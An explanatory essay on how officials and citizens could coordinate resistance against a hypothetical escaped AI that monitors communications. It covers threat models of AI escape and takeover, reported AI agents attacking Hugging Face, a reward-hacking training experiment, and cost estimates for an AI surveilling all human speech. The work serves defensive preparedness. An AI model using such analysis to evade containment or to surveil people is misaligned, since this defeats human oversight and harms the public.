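# Planning resistance when an AI may monitor all digital communications

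## The scenario and the planning problem

Planning under AI monitoring is a hypothetical problem in emergency preparedness. In the scenario, an AI system has escaped the control of the people responsible for it, resists attempts to stop it, and can read network traffic, files in cloud services and messages on personal devices. People who wanted to stop it would still have to agree on what was happening and what to do about it. They might do so by older means, such as meeting in person, carrying letters by hand or using computers that aren't connected to anything. The problem is to work out how much slower these methods are than a group chat and how many fewer people they reach.

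Nobody has faced this situation, and very little writing addresses it directly. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, calls the wider field of responding to runaway AI nascent and says the most relevant work dates from the past year. His framework covers what to switch off and how far to go. In a footnote, he turns to how the people switching things off would communicate, and suggests standing protocols for shutting down critical infrastructure when nobody can reach the people in charge of its controls.

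The LessWrong post *Non technical strategies for confronting a human level AI* comes closer to the question. It compares humans whose every message the AI can read to a chess player who sees only their own pieces and the opponent's pawns, while the opponent sees the whole board. It proposes that key decision-makers talk in SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), rooms that governments harden against eavesdropping. The analogy shows why being readable is a handicap but not how large the handicap is, and the remedy suits only people who have such rooms. Others may have stayed silent partly out of prudence, since an AI could read a published plan as easily as anyone else, and people disagree about whether to publish such plans at all.

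### Misaligned AI and loss of control

Here, a misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any propensity to behave in ways that conflict with what developers, users or society intend. That definition covers a chatbot that threatens a user. The narrower sense is more useful here because such a chatbot gives people no reason to avoid digital communication.

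The larger event is loss of control, which Gruetzemacher defines, quoting Bengio and colleagues, as a situation in which at least one general-purpose AI system is running outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher emphasises that last phrase. If regaining control is impossible, a response plan cannot help, and only what people did beforehand is useful. If it is extremely costly, people can still work to contain the system, neutralise it and recover.

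People living through the event probably could not tell which of these they were facing. They would still have reason to plan as though control were recoverable, because the plan may decide the outcome if they are right and would only be wasted effort if they are wrong. This argument gets weaker as the planned action gets more destructive. Cutting a country's power on a false alarm would do enormous harm without stopping any AI, so Gruetzemacher wants very high confidence before anyone takes a step that large.

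He also separates adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system works to undermine human control, from the accidental kind, in which control lapses because, for example, many AI systems interact faster than people can follow. Planners have an opponent to hide from only in the adversarial kind. In an accidental event, the remedy is to interrupt the systems quickly, so a group that spent days on couriers and quiet meetings would waste those days. A group that can't tell which kind it faces risks making this mistake.

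Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Some researchers cited by Bengio and colleagues think that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that oversight will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others find even human extinction plausible. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but at levels too low to bring about loss of control. Clark (2026) recounts in *Import AI 472* that AI agents have since set up their own communication channels. Bengio and colleagues add that although the risk is uncertain, managing it could take substantial advance preparation.

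### Monitoring and network control

Monitoring means reading or recording communications without changing them. Network control is the power to block, delay, alter or forge them. *Security Considerations Guidelines* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a guide for people who write internet standards, makes a similar distinction between passive attacks, such as picking passwords out of passing traffic, and active attacks, such as recording a message and sending it again later.

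The scenario assumes monitoring alone. Network control comes back in only where it would change the answer.

The assumption matters because an AI that only reads communications leaves the network working. Two officials can still phone each other to arrange a meeting and trust that the voice on the line is real. An AI that controls the network could forge a call cancelling the meeting, or cut off a city's connections on the morning of a strike. A plan that relies on the network for even one thing, such as a public signal to begin, is therefore sound against monitoring but doubtful against network control.

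However, network control could expose the AI, because people can notice that a message never came or compare two versions of an altered one when they next meet. Reading messages leaves much less to find, so an AI that gained from staying hidden would have some reason to only read them, at least early on. Nobody has evidence on how a real system would weigh these incentives.

### Four levels of access

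What the AI can learn from monitoring depends on where it has access. Four levels of access are enough for planning, and for simplicity each level includes the ones before it.

1. Metadata only. Metadata is data about a communication or a device (who, when, where, for how long) without the content. An itemised phone bill is metadata. Three calls to a clinic and then one to a pharmacy suggest a good deal, though the bill contains no word of the conversations.
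2. Content that networks and cloud services hold. The everyday example is webmail. The provider's computers store the letters and sort out the spam, so anything that takes over those computers can read the letters too. The same goes for most shared documents and many photo backups.
3. Compromised endpoints. An endpoint is the device on which someone writes or reads a message. If a jealous partner puts spyware on a phone, the partner can see each message as it appears on the screen. The spyware may also switch on the microphone and camera, and then a conversation in the same room is no safer than a text.
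4. Physical sensors and human informants. At this level the AI observes people through things that they neither own nor carry, such as a neighbour's doorbell camera or the number-plate reader at a car park. An informant may be a colleague who repeats what he heard at lunch, for money or under threat; Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could recruit human allies in such ways.

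End-to-end encryption, which popular messaging apps already provide, works at the second level. The sender's phone scrambles the message, the networks and servers in between pass along the scrambled text, and only the recipient's phone has the key that restores it. An AI that had taken over every server on the route could not read the message, as long as the encryption was sound and neither phone had saved a readable copy to the cloud. It would still have the metadata, because the servers need an address to deliver the message, so encryption does little at the first level.

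At the third level, encryption fails no matter how strong it is. The sender has to type the message in plain text and the recipient's phone has to display it in plain text, so spyware on either phone copies it before encryption or after decryption. In a group of twelve, one compromised phone exposes everything the members write to the group.

The engineers who design internet protocols know about this gap but mostly set it aside. *RFC 3552 additions* (Arkko and Farrell, 2020) quotes the assumption in Rescorla and Korver's guide that the attacker controls nearly all of the channel but the devices at either end have not been compromised. The guide describes protecting people when one of those devices is compromised as "extraordinarily difficult". The guide's assumption gives the attacker more control over the channel than the present scenario does, and far less over the devices. In a separate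 memo, Arkko argues that designers now have to consider endpoints that are compromised, malicious or at odds with their users' interests. He suggests some measures to limit the damage but concedes that protection is hard.

The problem therefore changes at the third level. Below it, planners can speak freely over an encrypted app and need to worry only about the pattern of their contacts. Once the AI is inside their devices, they need an offline channel, meaning any way of passing a message that uses no networked device. They can talk in person with their phones somewhere else, or carry a page by hand from a computer behind an air gap (a physical separation from every network). At the fourth level, these channels still hide the words, but somebody may be watching who enters the meeting place.

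### Who would plan, and what a plan has to deliver

Officials come to mind first because they can give lawful orders and some have hardened rooms. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) addresses its recommendations to governments, AI developers, outside researchers and the national institutes that test AI systems. Laboratory staff know the system best and may hold the credentials to stop it, but they spend the day on the machines the AI is most likely to reach.

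Infrastructure operators belong on the list too. Gruetzemacher names five things an AI system would need to operate at global scale: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and electric power. People work at nearly all of these, and an order to isolate a building cannot be carried out without someone who knows which cables to disconnect. The public lacks the authority to give such orders and the access to carry them out, but it is large, and its members do much of the work on which the other groups depend.

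Whoever the planners are, they need a shared diagnosis, a decision, assigned roles and a moment to act.

The diagnosis is probably the hardest of these, even when communications are working normally. Somani and colleagues find no common framework for analysing loss of control and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Loss of control will also most likely emerge gradually, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, senior officials playing Cabinet members spent much of their time discussing when a wave of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis. The fictional culprits were ordinary criminals using an AI model, a simpler case than a hidden AI. Disagreement about the diagnosis affects every later decision. Smith, Boudreaux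 and colleagues report in *Infinite Potential* (2025) that players in a US exercise favoured incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed.

A decision takes fewer words to communicate than a diagnosis, but people have to accept that whoever made it had the authority to do so. Each participant has to know their own role, but can often carry it out without knowing the rest of the plan. Timing matters because anyone who acts early warns the AI about everyone else.

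These four things differ greatly in how much information people have to communicate. A diagnosis may involve technical logs, rival explanations and many questions back and forth. A role might fit on a card, and a moment is a date and an hour. Offline channels work tolerably for short messages but badly for long arguments, so a group that settled its diagnosis, or at least its criteria for one, before the crisis would have much less to pass by hand.

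### Two cases

Two imaginary groups serve as running examples. In the first, a dozen officials agree to isolate a data centre where the AI is running. In the second, a million citizens agree to strike. Both groups are planning under monitoring, but they have little else in common.

| | A dozen officials isolate a data centre | A million citizens strike |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Twelve people examine the evidence and question one another | Most people take it on trust from someone they know |
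| Decision | One person with authority can make it | Each person decides, partly by guessing what the others will do |
| Roles | Different for each: the legal order, the network links, the power, the guards | Nearly the same for all: stay away from work |
| Moment | An hour that twelve people can settle in one room | A date that has to reach a million people |
| If the AI learns early | It may copy itself elsewhere, and the plan loses its point | It can work against the strike, which may go ahead anyway |

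Twelve officials form 66 pairs (12 × 11 ÷ 2), so in one evening each could ask every other in person whether they would take part. A million strikers form about 500 billion pairs. No striker can know more than a small fraction of the others, so their agreement has to rest on something other than personal acquaintance.

The officials have little time to act. On the scale Gruetzemacher uses, action against a single facility is the mildest class of containment and requires no coordinated restrictions on infrastructure. He also describes a short window in which an AI system has escaped but has not yet established itself elsewhere. Isolating one building is decisive only during that window. Afterward, copies may be sitting on other people's servers or in pieces across consumer devices, inactive until people become less vigilant.

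An AI that can read a whole country's phones has clearly operated outside its own data centre, and it may well have left copies of itself elsewhere. This strains the officials' example, which assumes an AI that monitors widely but still runs mostly in one place. That is possible, because spyware that sends text back to the AI needs far less hardware than a large AI model does. But the better the monitoring, the less likely it is that the AI runs in only one data centre, so the officials should first ask whether there are others to isolate.

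The strikers have a different weak point. A strike puts pressure on the AI, if at all, through the people who run power stations, networks and factories, or through the governments and companies that could still switch the system off. Robots able to do these workers' jobs would remove the first kind of pressure. Surprise matters much less to the strikers than to the officials. A million people can hardly keep a secret, so their plan has to work even if the AI knows the date.

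## Preparing before a crisis and deciding what to keep secret

Secrecy is much more valuable to the officials than to the strikers, but it has drawbacks for both groups. Information that planners keep off the network travels more slowly, and fewer people can catch errors in it. Planners should therefore decide what they need to hide before anyone chooses a courier or a meeting room.

Planners will mostly have to decide before a crisis what to keep secret, at a time when no AI is working against them but one may later read everything they wrote.

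### Whether to publish the plan

An argument for secrecy circulated among AI safety researchers in 2022. Developers train AI systems on as much text as they can collect, perhaps including documents that people believe are private, so a future AI would know the published plans for controlling it. If a plan tells engineers to shut the system down and retrain it when they see a particular warning sign, an AI that has read the plan has a reason to hide that sign. The engineers would then find nothing wrong and trust the system more than if they had never looked. On this view, researchers should recruit and campaign on the internet but keep sensitive work off it, much as the Manhattan Project kept its research inside a closed group.

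The reply on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, is that secrecy would rarely change the outcome, because most AIs would be either too weak to win even after reading the plans or capable enough to win without them. Secrecy would also slow the whole field, because researchers learn from one another's posts and many of them discovered the subject on public forums.

Nobody has measured the quantities that matter in this dispute, but invented numbers can show how the choice depends on them. Suppose a hundred AIs might one day oppose a plan. A plan with no fatal flaw would stop thirty of them even if they had read it, would stop another twenty only if they hadn't, and would never stop the remaining fifty. Suppose also that a plan has a one in three chance of a fatal flaw if no outsider has checked it, and that public criticism cuts this to one in six.

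- If the planners keep everything secret, they stop 50 × 2/3, or about 33 of the hundred.
- If they publish everything, they stop 30 × 5/6, or 25.
- If they publish the method for criticism and hide only the details that the AI would need, they stop 50 × 5/6, or about 42.

With these numbers, full secrecy stops more AIs than full publication. If the middle group had only five AIs and the other fifteen were unstoppable, full secrecy would stop about 23 and full publication would still stop 25. The two policies stop equal numbers when the middle group is between seven and eight, so the reply is right if such AIs are as rare as it assumes. But publishing the method and hiding the details stops the most AIs in either case, as long as the planners can separate the method from the details.

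Game theory suggests that the officials can often publish most of a plan and keep only a few details secret. Supporters of secrecy point out that in rock-paper-scissors, unlike chess, a player whose strategy is public can lose every time, because an opponent who knows what you will play always beats you. But a player can safely announce that they will choose at random, with equal chances, as long as they hide their choice for the current round. In the same way, the officials could publish a procedure for isolating data centres and keep back only the hour, the building and the names.

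The argument for secrecy holds for plans that rely on surprise or on a test that the AI could learn to pass. The argument against secrecy holds for general emergency procedures, laws that give someone the authority to act, research into how AI systems work, and anything a million people have to know anyway.

Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. Without published criteria, people in a crisis will argue about whether it has begun, but an AI could read any published threshold and stay below it. Publishing the criteria people need to reach agreement but keeping some of the tests secret would partly solve this problem.

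Outside criticism matters most for documents on which many lives depend. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* proposes a compromise for AI developers: let outside scientists criticise the safety case (the developer's argument that a system is safe), but keep the system's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of terrorists' hands. Emergency planners could similarly open some of their material to outside critics and keep the rest secret.

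### What an AI might learn from the discussion itself

Publication might also do harm by changing how an AI behaves, even if it reveals no plans. The EA Forum post *consider keeping your threat models private* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained models of five sizes on invented documents. One set of documents claimed that Anthropic's model Claude often "reward hacks" (games the measure of success instead of doing the task), and another claimed that it doesn't. In the largest model, the first set roughly doubled the rate of reward hacking, though the documents made only general claims about Claude and included no transcripts of the behaviour.

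This is weaker evidence for secrecy than it sounds. The larger set of documents ran to about 112 million words, far more than a few worried people could write about any one threat. Anthropic's usual later training also removed the increase. The post favours keeping most discussion public and holding back only threats that are new, hard to think of without special knowledge, or exceptionally horrific.

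The dispute resumed in 2026, after agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We need a global training cutoff of April 2026* urges developers to exclude any material that resulted from the attack when they train new models, so that the models don't learn how the agents coordinated or how people caught them. A commenter objects that the problem came from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and had little to do with stories about misbehaving AIs. Developers could test this by training models with and without reports of the attack, as the post suggests.

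A training cutoff would not keep a contingency plan secret from the AI. In this scenario, the AI can read the web and people's cloud accounts while it is running, so it could find the plan when needed.

### Fog of war and the more capable opponent

The best-known argument for hiding plans during the crisis itself uses the one-sided chess game from the previous section. Humanity plays White, and the AI, which sees the whole board, plays Black. When Black moves a piece other than a pawn, it writes the move down and says nothing unless the move captures a piece or gives check. White occasionally tries an illegal move because it can't see a piece in the way, and then gets another try.

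A chess player who can see the enemy queen gains time as well as information, because the player doesn't have to work out where it might be and can look further ahead instead. An AI that reads every message has the same advantage. If the humans talk where it can't listen, they restore the "fog of war" on both sides, and the AI has to prepare for several things they might do.

How much this helps depends on how many of those things the AI can prepare for. Suppose the officials have five workable ways to isolate the data centre and the AI can block two. If it reads their plan, it blocks the one they chose and they fail. If it can't read the plan and they choose at random, they have a 60% chance of picking one it hasn't blocked. But if the AI can block all five, they fail even if they keep their plan secret.

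People who doubt the value of secrecy expect that last case. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast co-written by Kokotajlo, describes misaligned AIs taking over. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argued that people could defend themselves against each of the weapons those AIs might use. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) replies that by then the AIs would be better players and also hold "the better hand of cards". In the comments, Abram Demski adds that a superintelligent AI would probably find a better method than any that people could think of, and that in this story AIs would be building the defences and could build bad ones.

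The card metaphor helps here because it separates skill from information. Secrecy improves the humans' hand and does nothing for their play.

Chess with hidden pieces gives some evidence that a stronger player can still win with limited information. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, in which neither player sees the whole board. Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, often as many as a million. It samples at most a few hundred of these, works out a strategy that allows for what the opponent may believe, and sometimes picks its move at random to be unpredictable. It scored 85.1% over 1,000 games against the previous best program, and Zhang and Sandholm also found it stronger than human players, including the world's top-ranked one.

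However, Obscuro's opponents couldn't see its pieces either, so these games don't show how much White would gain by restoring the fog in the one-sided version. The weaker program also won 133 of the 1,000 games, and planners facing extinction would value such a chance. The comparison with real life is loose, because Obscuro knows all the rules and can list every position that might be on the board, while nobody can list everything a government might do next. That could hurt the AI, which can't prepare for a move it hasn't thought of, or the humans, who may not recognise the AI's move when they see it.

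Secrecy is most useful against an AI that is short of hardware, time or helpers, such as one that escaped recently. Kokotajlo expects real events to be messier than his scenario and accepts that slower progress in AI would leave more room for defences. Demski's point about AI-built defences suggests the modest precaution of planning with tools that people had before the AI could tamper with them.

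### Plans that work even when the AI knows them

Some emergency measures are useful even if the AI knows about them, just as locks are useful even though burglars know about them. Planners can publish these measures, invite criticism and practise them openly.

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater of the US research organisation RAND look for safeguards that would hold even against a superintelligent AI because they rest on limits of computation, information theory and physics. Their example has two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange messages while an AI called AIvan tries to read them. As AIvan's assumed abilities grow from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, shield their equipment against stray radio signals, adopt encryption meant to withstand quantum computers and finally use a one-time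 pad, a truly random key that they never reuse. AIvan may still find a way in, but each layer makes it use more time, computing power or energy and gives people a better chance of noticing.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater call this a hypothesis and have not tested it against a superintelligent AI, since none is available. One objection is that human attackers have already defeated several of these safeguards. The Stuxnet malware crossed an air gap, for example, and shielding doesn't help if somebody persuades Bob to hand over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is unreliable and risks discovery, and that defenders can make it harder by requiring several people to act together or by splitting a secret among them.

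Requiring more keyholders also makes it more likely that one of them will be unavailable. Suppose the AI has a 20% chance of winning over any one keyholder, and each keyholder has a 90% chance of being available when needed.

| Who has to agree | Chance that the AI wins over enough people | Chance that enough people are available |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 20% | 90% |
| All of three | 0.8% | 73% |
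| Any three of five | 5.8% | 99% |

Requiring three of five keyholders looks like the best choice for most emergency plans, because a plan that fails one time in four for lack of people is too unreliable. But the calculation holds only if the keyholders are independent. If all five work in the same office and trust the same colleague, an AI that deceives that colleague may compromise all five at once.

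Gruetzemacher applies the same reasoning to infrastructure. One of his examples is a robot that stops working unless people periodically renew its cryptographic permission, with the check built into hardware that software can't override. Another is a power station that people can always shut down by hand and that nobody can restart without two-person physical authentication. Measures like these would help the dozen officials. If the data centre had a physical switch, the AI would gain less from knowing about it, because it couldn't remove the switch over the network. The AI might still find a person to guard or break the switch, or copy itself elsewhere before anyone got there, so the officials would still have reason to hide when they planned to act.

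He also claims that visible resilience is a deterrent. If people had closed off the easy routes to seizing control, an AI would face a harder planning problem and a greater chance of failure, and it might decide not to try. This only works if the threat of containment is credible. A government that would starve its own population by shutting down the networks probably won't shut them down, and an AI could work that out. Stored food, medical supplies and backup power would therefore help deter the AI as well as keep people alive, because they would make leaders more willing to order a shutdown.

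The reasoning resembles nuclear deterrence, but nobody has evidence that it would work on an AI. Deterrence also wouldn't prevent an accidental loss of control, where no adversary is weighing its chances. Gruetzemacher notes that a system expecting its developers to replace it soon might take large risks anyway. An AI that knows about the defences might also wait longer and hide better, making it harder for planners to detect.

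Still, deterrence gives planners a reason to publicise what they can do, including that they can meet and decide without using a network. A capability can deter the AI only if the AI knows about it, but the AI doesn't need to know who will use it or when.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

The closest evidence on whether the people in charge would think to prepare comes from RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, which Smith and colleagues ran four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The participants played senior US national security officials advising the president, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

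| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Current and former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, 11 of them in the last run. The groups were therefore quite different, which RAND wanted because it hoped to collect ideas from people with varied experience.

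In the first turn, a cyberattack has struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are under way in other countries, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss whom to blame, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have established that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. The players reconsider their earlier advice and recommend what to do now.

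Smith and colleagues drew up a list of seven capabilities that players wanted to have:

1. A way to shut down selected vehicles, robots and other computer-controlled machinery, in cooperation with the companies that make and run them.
2. Rapid analysis of AI models and cyberattacks, including who owns an AI agent and whether an attack was deliberate.
3. Options for deterring other countries from taking advantage of the crisis.
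4. Means of attacking the rogue AI, from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.
5. Secure or trusted communications.
6. Backups for critical infrastructure such as finance, food and health care.
7. A back channel to China for discussing a rogue AI.

Players in all four runs wanted to shut down infected machinery, strike back at the AI, restore infrastructure from backups and cooperate with China. All four groups also recommended responses that would need large-scale coordination with companies, foreign partners and civil society. But players in only one run pointed out that an AI like this would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the government would need another trusted way to communicate. Smith and colleagues say in their key takeaways that many participants saw a need for secure communications, but their detailed account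 mentions the telecommunications point in only one run.

This is the most relevant finding for offline planning, but it is weak evidence because the point came up in only one of four runs. If these runs were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of groups that would raise the point would be about 1% to 81%. They weren't a random sample, since RAND chose participants for their experience and made small changes to the scenario between runs.

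The format may also have hidden the problem from the players. The facilitator brought all the decision-makers together, an expert briefed them, and nobody had to get a message to anyone outside the meeting. They could say "coordinate with the power companies" without finding out that they had no safe way to call one. With only two hours, players who spend much of the time arguing about China may never discuss whether their phones are safe to use.

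Such games are good for exploring problems whose structure is still unclear, which is how RAND uses them. A tabletop exercise can reveal that experienced people overlook something or want two things that conflict. It can't show how often a real group would make the same mistake, or whether the equipment participants ask for would work. It is even weaker evidence of how an AI would behave, because the AI in this exercise followed a script. The scripted AI was also much more conspicuous than one that secretly reads people's messages, so the exercise may understate how hard the diagnosis would be.

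Players also listed isolating potentially compromised data centres as a "no-regret" response, one worth taking whoever was behind the attack. The dozen officials could therefore agree in advance to isolate a suspect building before knowing whether a rogue AI was inside it. Players agreed less about the role of the public, which would include the million strikers. In the two runs that discussed it, some players favoured letting civilians destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. They agreed only that the government would need a message prepared.

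The players also said that the United States needed a detailed response plan before a crisis but hadn't yet done the thinking for one.

### What has to exist beforehand

A response plan needs some things that people can't safely create once monitoring has begun. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) likewise emphasises tools that policymakers can use today to prepare for later threats. Four items matter most for offline planning, and all of them take few resources to prepare in ordinary times.

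The planners need to know in advance which engineer can disconnect the building and who may sign the order, because looking these people up during the crisis would show the AI whom to watch. A paper list avoids this but goes out of date. If 15% of post-holders change jobs each year, about three names on a list of twelve will be wrong after two years (12 × (1 − 0.85²) ≈ 3.3). Listing posts instead of names only partly helps, because a successor inherits the authority to sign but not the trust the planners had in the previous post-holder.

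They also need somewhere to meet. Arranging a meeting by phone would give the AI the time and place, so people need to know in advance where to go and which events should prompt them to go there. A government may have a hardened room, while a civic group may have only a hall that its members already visit every week, but their presence there won't seem unusual.

Shared keys let people recognise a genuine message or read an encrypted one. Once the AI is inside their devices, it can copy any new keys they exchange electronically. Twelve officials would need 66 keys to give every pair its own. They could share a single key instead, but then one leak would expose everyone's messages. In either case, they could hand out the keys at one meeting if they held it early enough. A million strikers can't distribute keys this way, so their plan shouldn't depend on having them.

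The last item is delegated authority, which allows somebody to act when the person normally in charge is out of reach. It includes standing orders, which tell people in advance what to do under stated conditions, and the default protocols Gruetzemacher suggests. Delegation greatly reduces the need for communication, but it also lets fewer people make a larger mistake. A rule that takes effect when headquarters falls silent is particularly risky, because anyone who can cut the telephone lines can trigger it. That includes an AI that controls the network, though not one that can only read messages. For severe measures, it would be safer to require both silence and some sign of the emergency that people can check with their own eyes.

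Some existing emergency arrangements cover parts of this preparation. The Institute for Security and Technology's CATALINK project aims to build a resilient global communications system to help prevent conflicts from starting or escalating. This is close to the channel RAND's players wanted with China. Governments also keep backup radio in case the telephone system fails.

However, systems like these mainly protect against losing contact, while the problem under monitoring is that the AI is listening to a network that still works. An unencrypted radio is less private than a telephone, since anyone in range with a receiver can hear it, and an encrypted one is only as safe as the devices at each end. Planners can borrow practices from emergency systems, such as naming deputies and testing regularly, but they shouldn't assume that a backup system is private.

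### Finding out whether it works

Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers set up clear escalation protocols and test them with regular exercises. Talking through an offline plan around a table is not enough, because the likely failures are practical. For example, the locks on the hall may have changed, the deputy may never have been told that she is the deputy, or someone may have stored the paper instructions as a photograph on his phone.

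A drill would expose these problems. On an ordinary working day, an organiser tells one of the twelve officials in person that an exercise has begun and that nobody may use a networked device for it. Observers then record how long the group takes to assemble, who never arrives, who reaches for a phone, and whether those present have the authority and information to issue the order. The drill can end when the engineer has a valid order in her hand, so nothing has to be disconnected.

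A plan that depends on everybody will often fail even when each person is reliable. If each of the twelve has a 90% chance of being reachable and able to do their part, all twelve succeed only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). Giving each post a deputy who is equally reliable and independent of the first person raises the chance that every post is covered to 89% (0.99¹²). Few people would guess that the difference is so large, but a couple of failed drills would show them.

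Drills are much better at finding faults than at proving that a group is reliable. A group that passes ten drills in a row could still have a true failure rate as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and in a real emergency its members would also be frightened and worried about their families.

Rehearsals could also reveal who takes part, where they meet and how quickly they act to an AI that is already watching or that later reads the records. The officials could practise in a different building and write up only the faults, but then they would miss problems specific to the real building, such as new locks. They can rehearse the parts of the plan they have chosen to publish as often as they like without this risk.

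## Estimating what the AI can see and hear

A rehearsal exposes the officials only if the AI can observe it, and the scenario so far assumes that the AI can observe a great deal. Planners need a better estimate, because they may bring their phones to a meeting if they underestimate the AI's reach and may never dare to meet if they overestimate it.

Suppose two of the dozen officials discuss in a car park which engineer can disconnect the data centre. To learn of the plan, the AI has to pick up the conversation through a microphone, transcribe it, link the voices to two named people and their ten colleagues, and infer that the group means to disconnect the data centre. If each step worked 80% of the time, the AI would complete all four 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

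This figure understates the risk because the officials will have more than one conversation. If they have four, the AI's chance of following at least one rises to 88%. The AI can also work around a step that fails. Even without sound, it may notice that two phones spent twenty minutes in the same car park.

### Why the Stasi ran short of listeners

Human secret police were limited by the steps that took labour. The best-documented case is the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the BStU, the German agency that took charge of its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the country's population as 16 million, so there was one full-time employee for every 176 people, or one employee or collaborator for every 57.

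Even this many people could not listen to everybody. In a chapter of the Bundesarchiv's *Staatssicherheit. Ein Lesebuch zur DDR-Geheimpolizei*, Arno Polzin writes that about 2,000 people steamed letters open and tried to return them to the post within twelve hours. According to an internal Stasi thesis, each reader handled about 800 letters a day, or one every 36 seconds of an eight-hour shift, but Polzin doubts that anyone could keep this up. Another 1,000 or so people tapped domestic telephones, always starting from a particular person or number.

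Polzin writes that in the late 1980s the Stasi could have listened to at most 4,000 calls at once, but had nowhere near enough staff to evaluate them. Schmole, in *Abhören, Beobachten, Verwanzen und Markieren*, a history of the tapping department, puts the capacity in East Berlin alone at nearly 20,000. The figures may measure different things, such as lines the equipment could connect and calls it could record. Either way, the Stasi could tap more calls than its staff could evaluate.

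Schmole also found records showing that only a small share of intercepted calls yielded useful information or transcripts. On one day in October 1978, a unit listened to fourteen lines between West and East Berlin and recorded 783 calls. Its staff extracted 33 items they considered useful, including one about a planned escape. In the first nine months of 1989, the Leipzig office tapped 248,325 calls and produced 14,945 transcripts, about one for every seventeen calls.

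By a rough calculation, the Stasi would have needed more than thirty times its full-time staff to listen to everything East Germans said. If each person spoke 13,000 words a day at 150 words a minute, they spoke for 87 minutes a day. Listening to everyone once would have taken 2.9 million people working eight-hour shifts with no days off.

An AI doesn't need these people. Forethought, a research organisation, points out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators need other people to stay in power, and that advanced AI could replace those people. It estimates that by 2030 AI companies could run millions or billions of copies of an AI around the clock, if each copy used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. Forethought is mainly worried about human leaders who seize power, but a misaligned AI with enough hardware would have the same advantage, and its copies wouldn't get bored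 of reading letters.

The Stasi's other difficulties apply less to an AI. Many East Germans had no telephone. Schmole counts 1.3 million outstanding applications, with waits of ten years or more. Tape was so scarce that staff quickly erased recordings and reused it. Room bugs took long preparation, and according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi documents, running water or a radio could make the recording useless. An AI would have plenty of storage and far more microphones already in place, but it would still have to deal with background noise.

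### The cost of reading everything

Language models read text in tokens, short chunks that average about three quarters of an English word, and companies that run the models charge by the token. This makes it easy to estimate the cost of reading everything everyone says.

The number of words comes from *Are women really not more talkative than men?*, a study that sampled the daily lives of 2,197 people in 631,030 short audio recordings. Men spoke 11,950 words a day on average and women 13,349, so 13,000 is a reasonable round figure. Individuals ranged from under 100 words a day to over 120,000. The University of Arizona's *Do women talk more than men?* reports that the average also seems to have fallen over the years in which researchers collected the recordings, so the figure may already be a little high, and it is certainly too high for babies.

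Eight billion people speaking 13,000 words each produce about 1.04 × 10¹⁴ words a day. At 1.3 tokens per word, that is 1.35 × 10¹⁴ tokens. If a cheap model costs $0.07 per million tokens, reading them all would cost about $9.5 million a day, or $3.5 billion a year. The Leipzig office tapped 248,325 calls in nine months. If each call lasted five minutes, a model could read all the transcripts for about $17 at the same price.

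The estimate assumes a price of $0.07 per million tokens, but prices differ widely between models and change often. Each dollar per million tokens adds $135 million a day, so a model that costs $3 per million tokens would bring the daily bill to about $406 million. However, the price of the best models hardly affects the answer, because the AI could have the cheap model read all the text and pass only the most suspicious 1% to the expensive one, which would add about $4 million a day.

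Transcribing speech would probably cost the AI more than reading the text. The same 13,000 words a day come to about 11.6 billion hours of speech worldwide. Even at one cent per hour, transcribing it would cost $116 million a day, twelve times the cost of reading. Transcription would have to cost less than a tenth of a cent per hour to be the cheaper step. The AI could avoid most of this expense by making each phone transcribe the speech it picks up and send only the text, which would be well under a megabyte a day. But doing this all day would make the phone run warm and drain its battery, which would lead some owners to take it to a repair shop.

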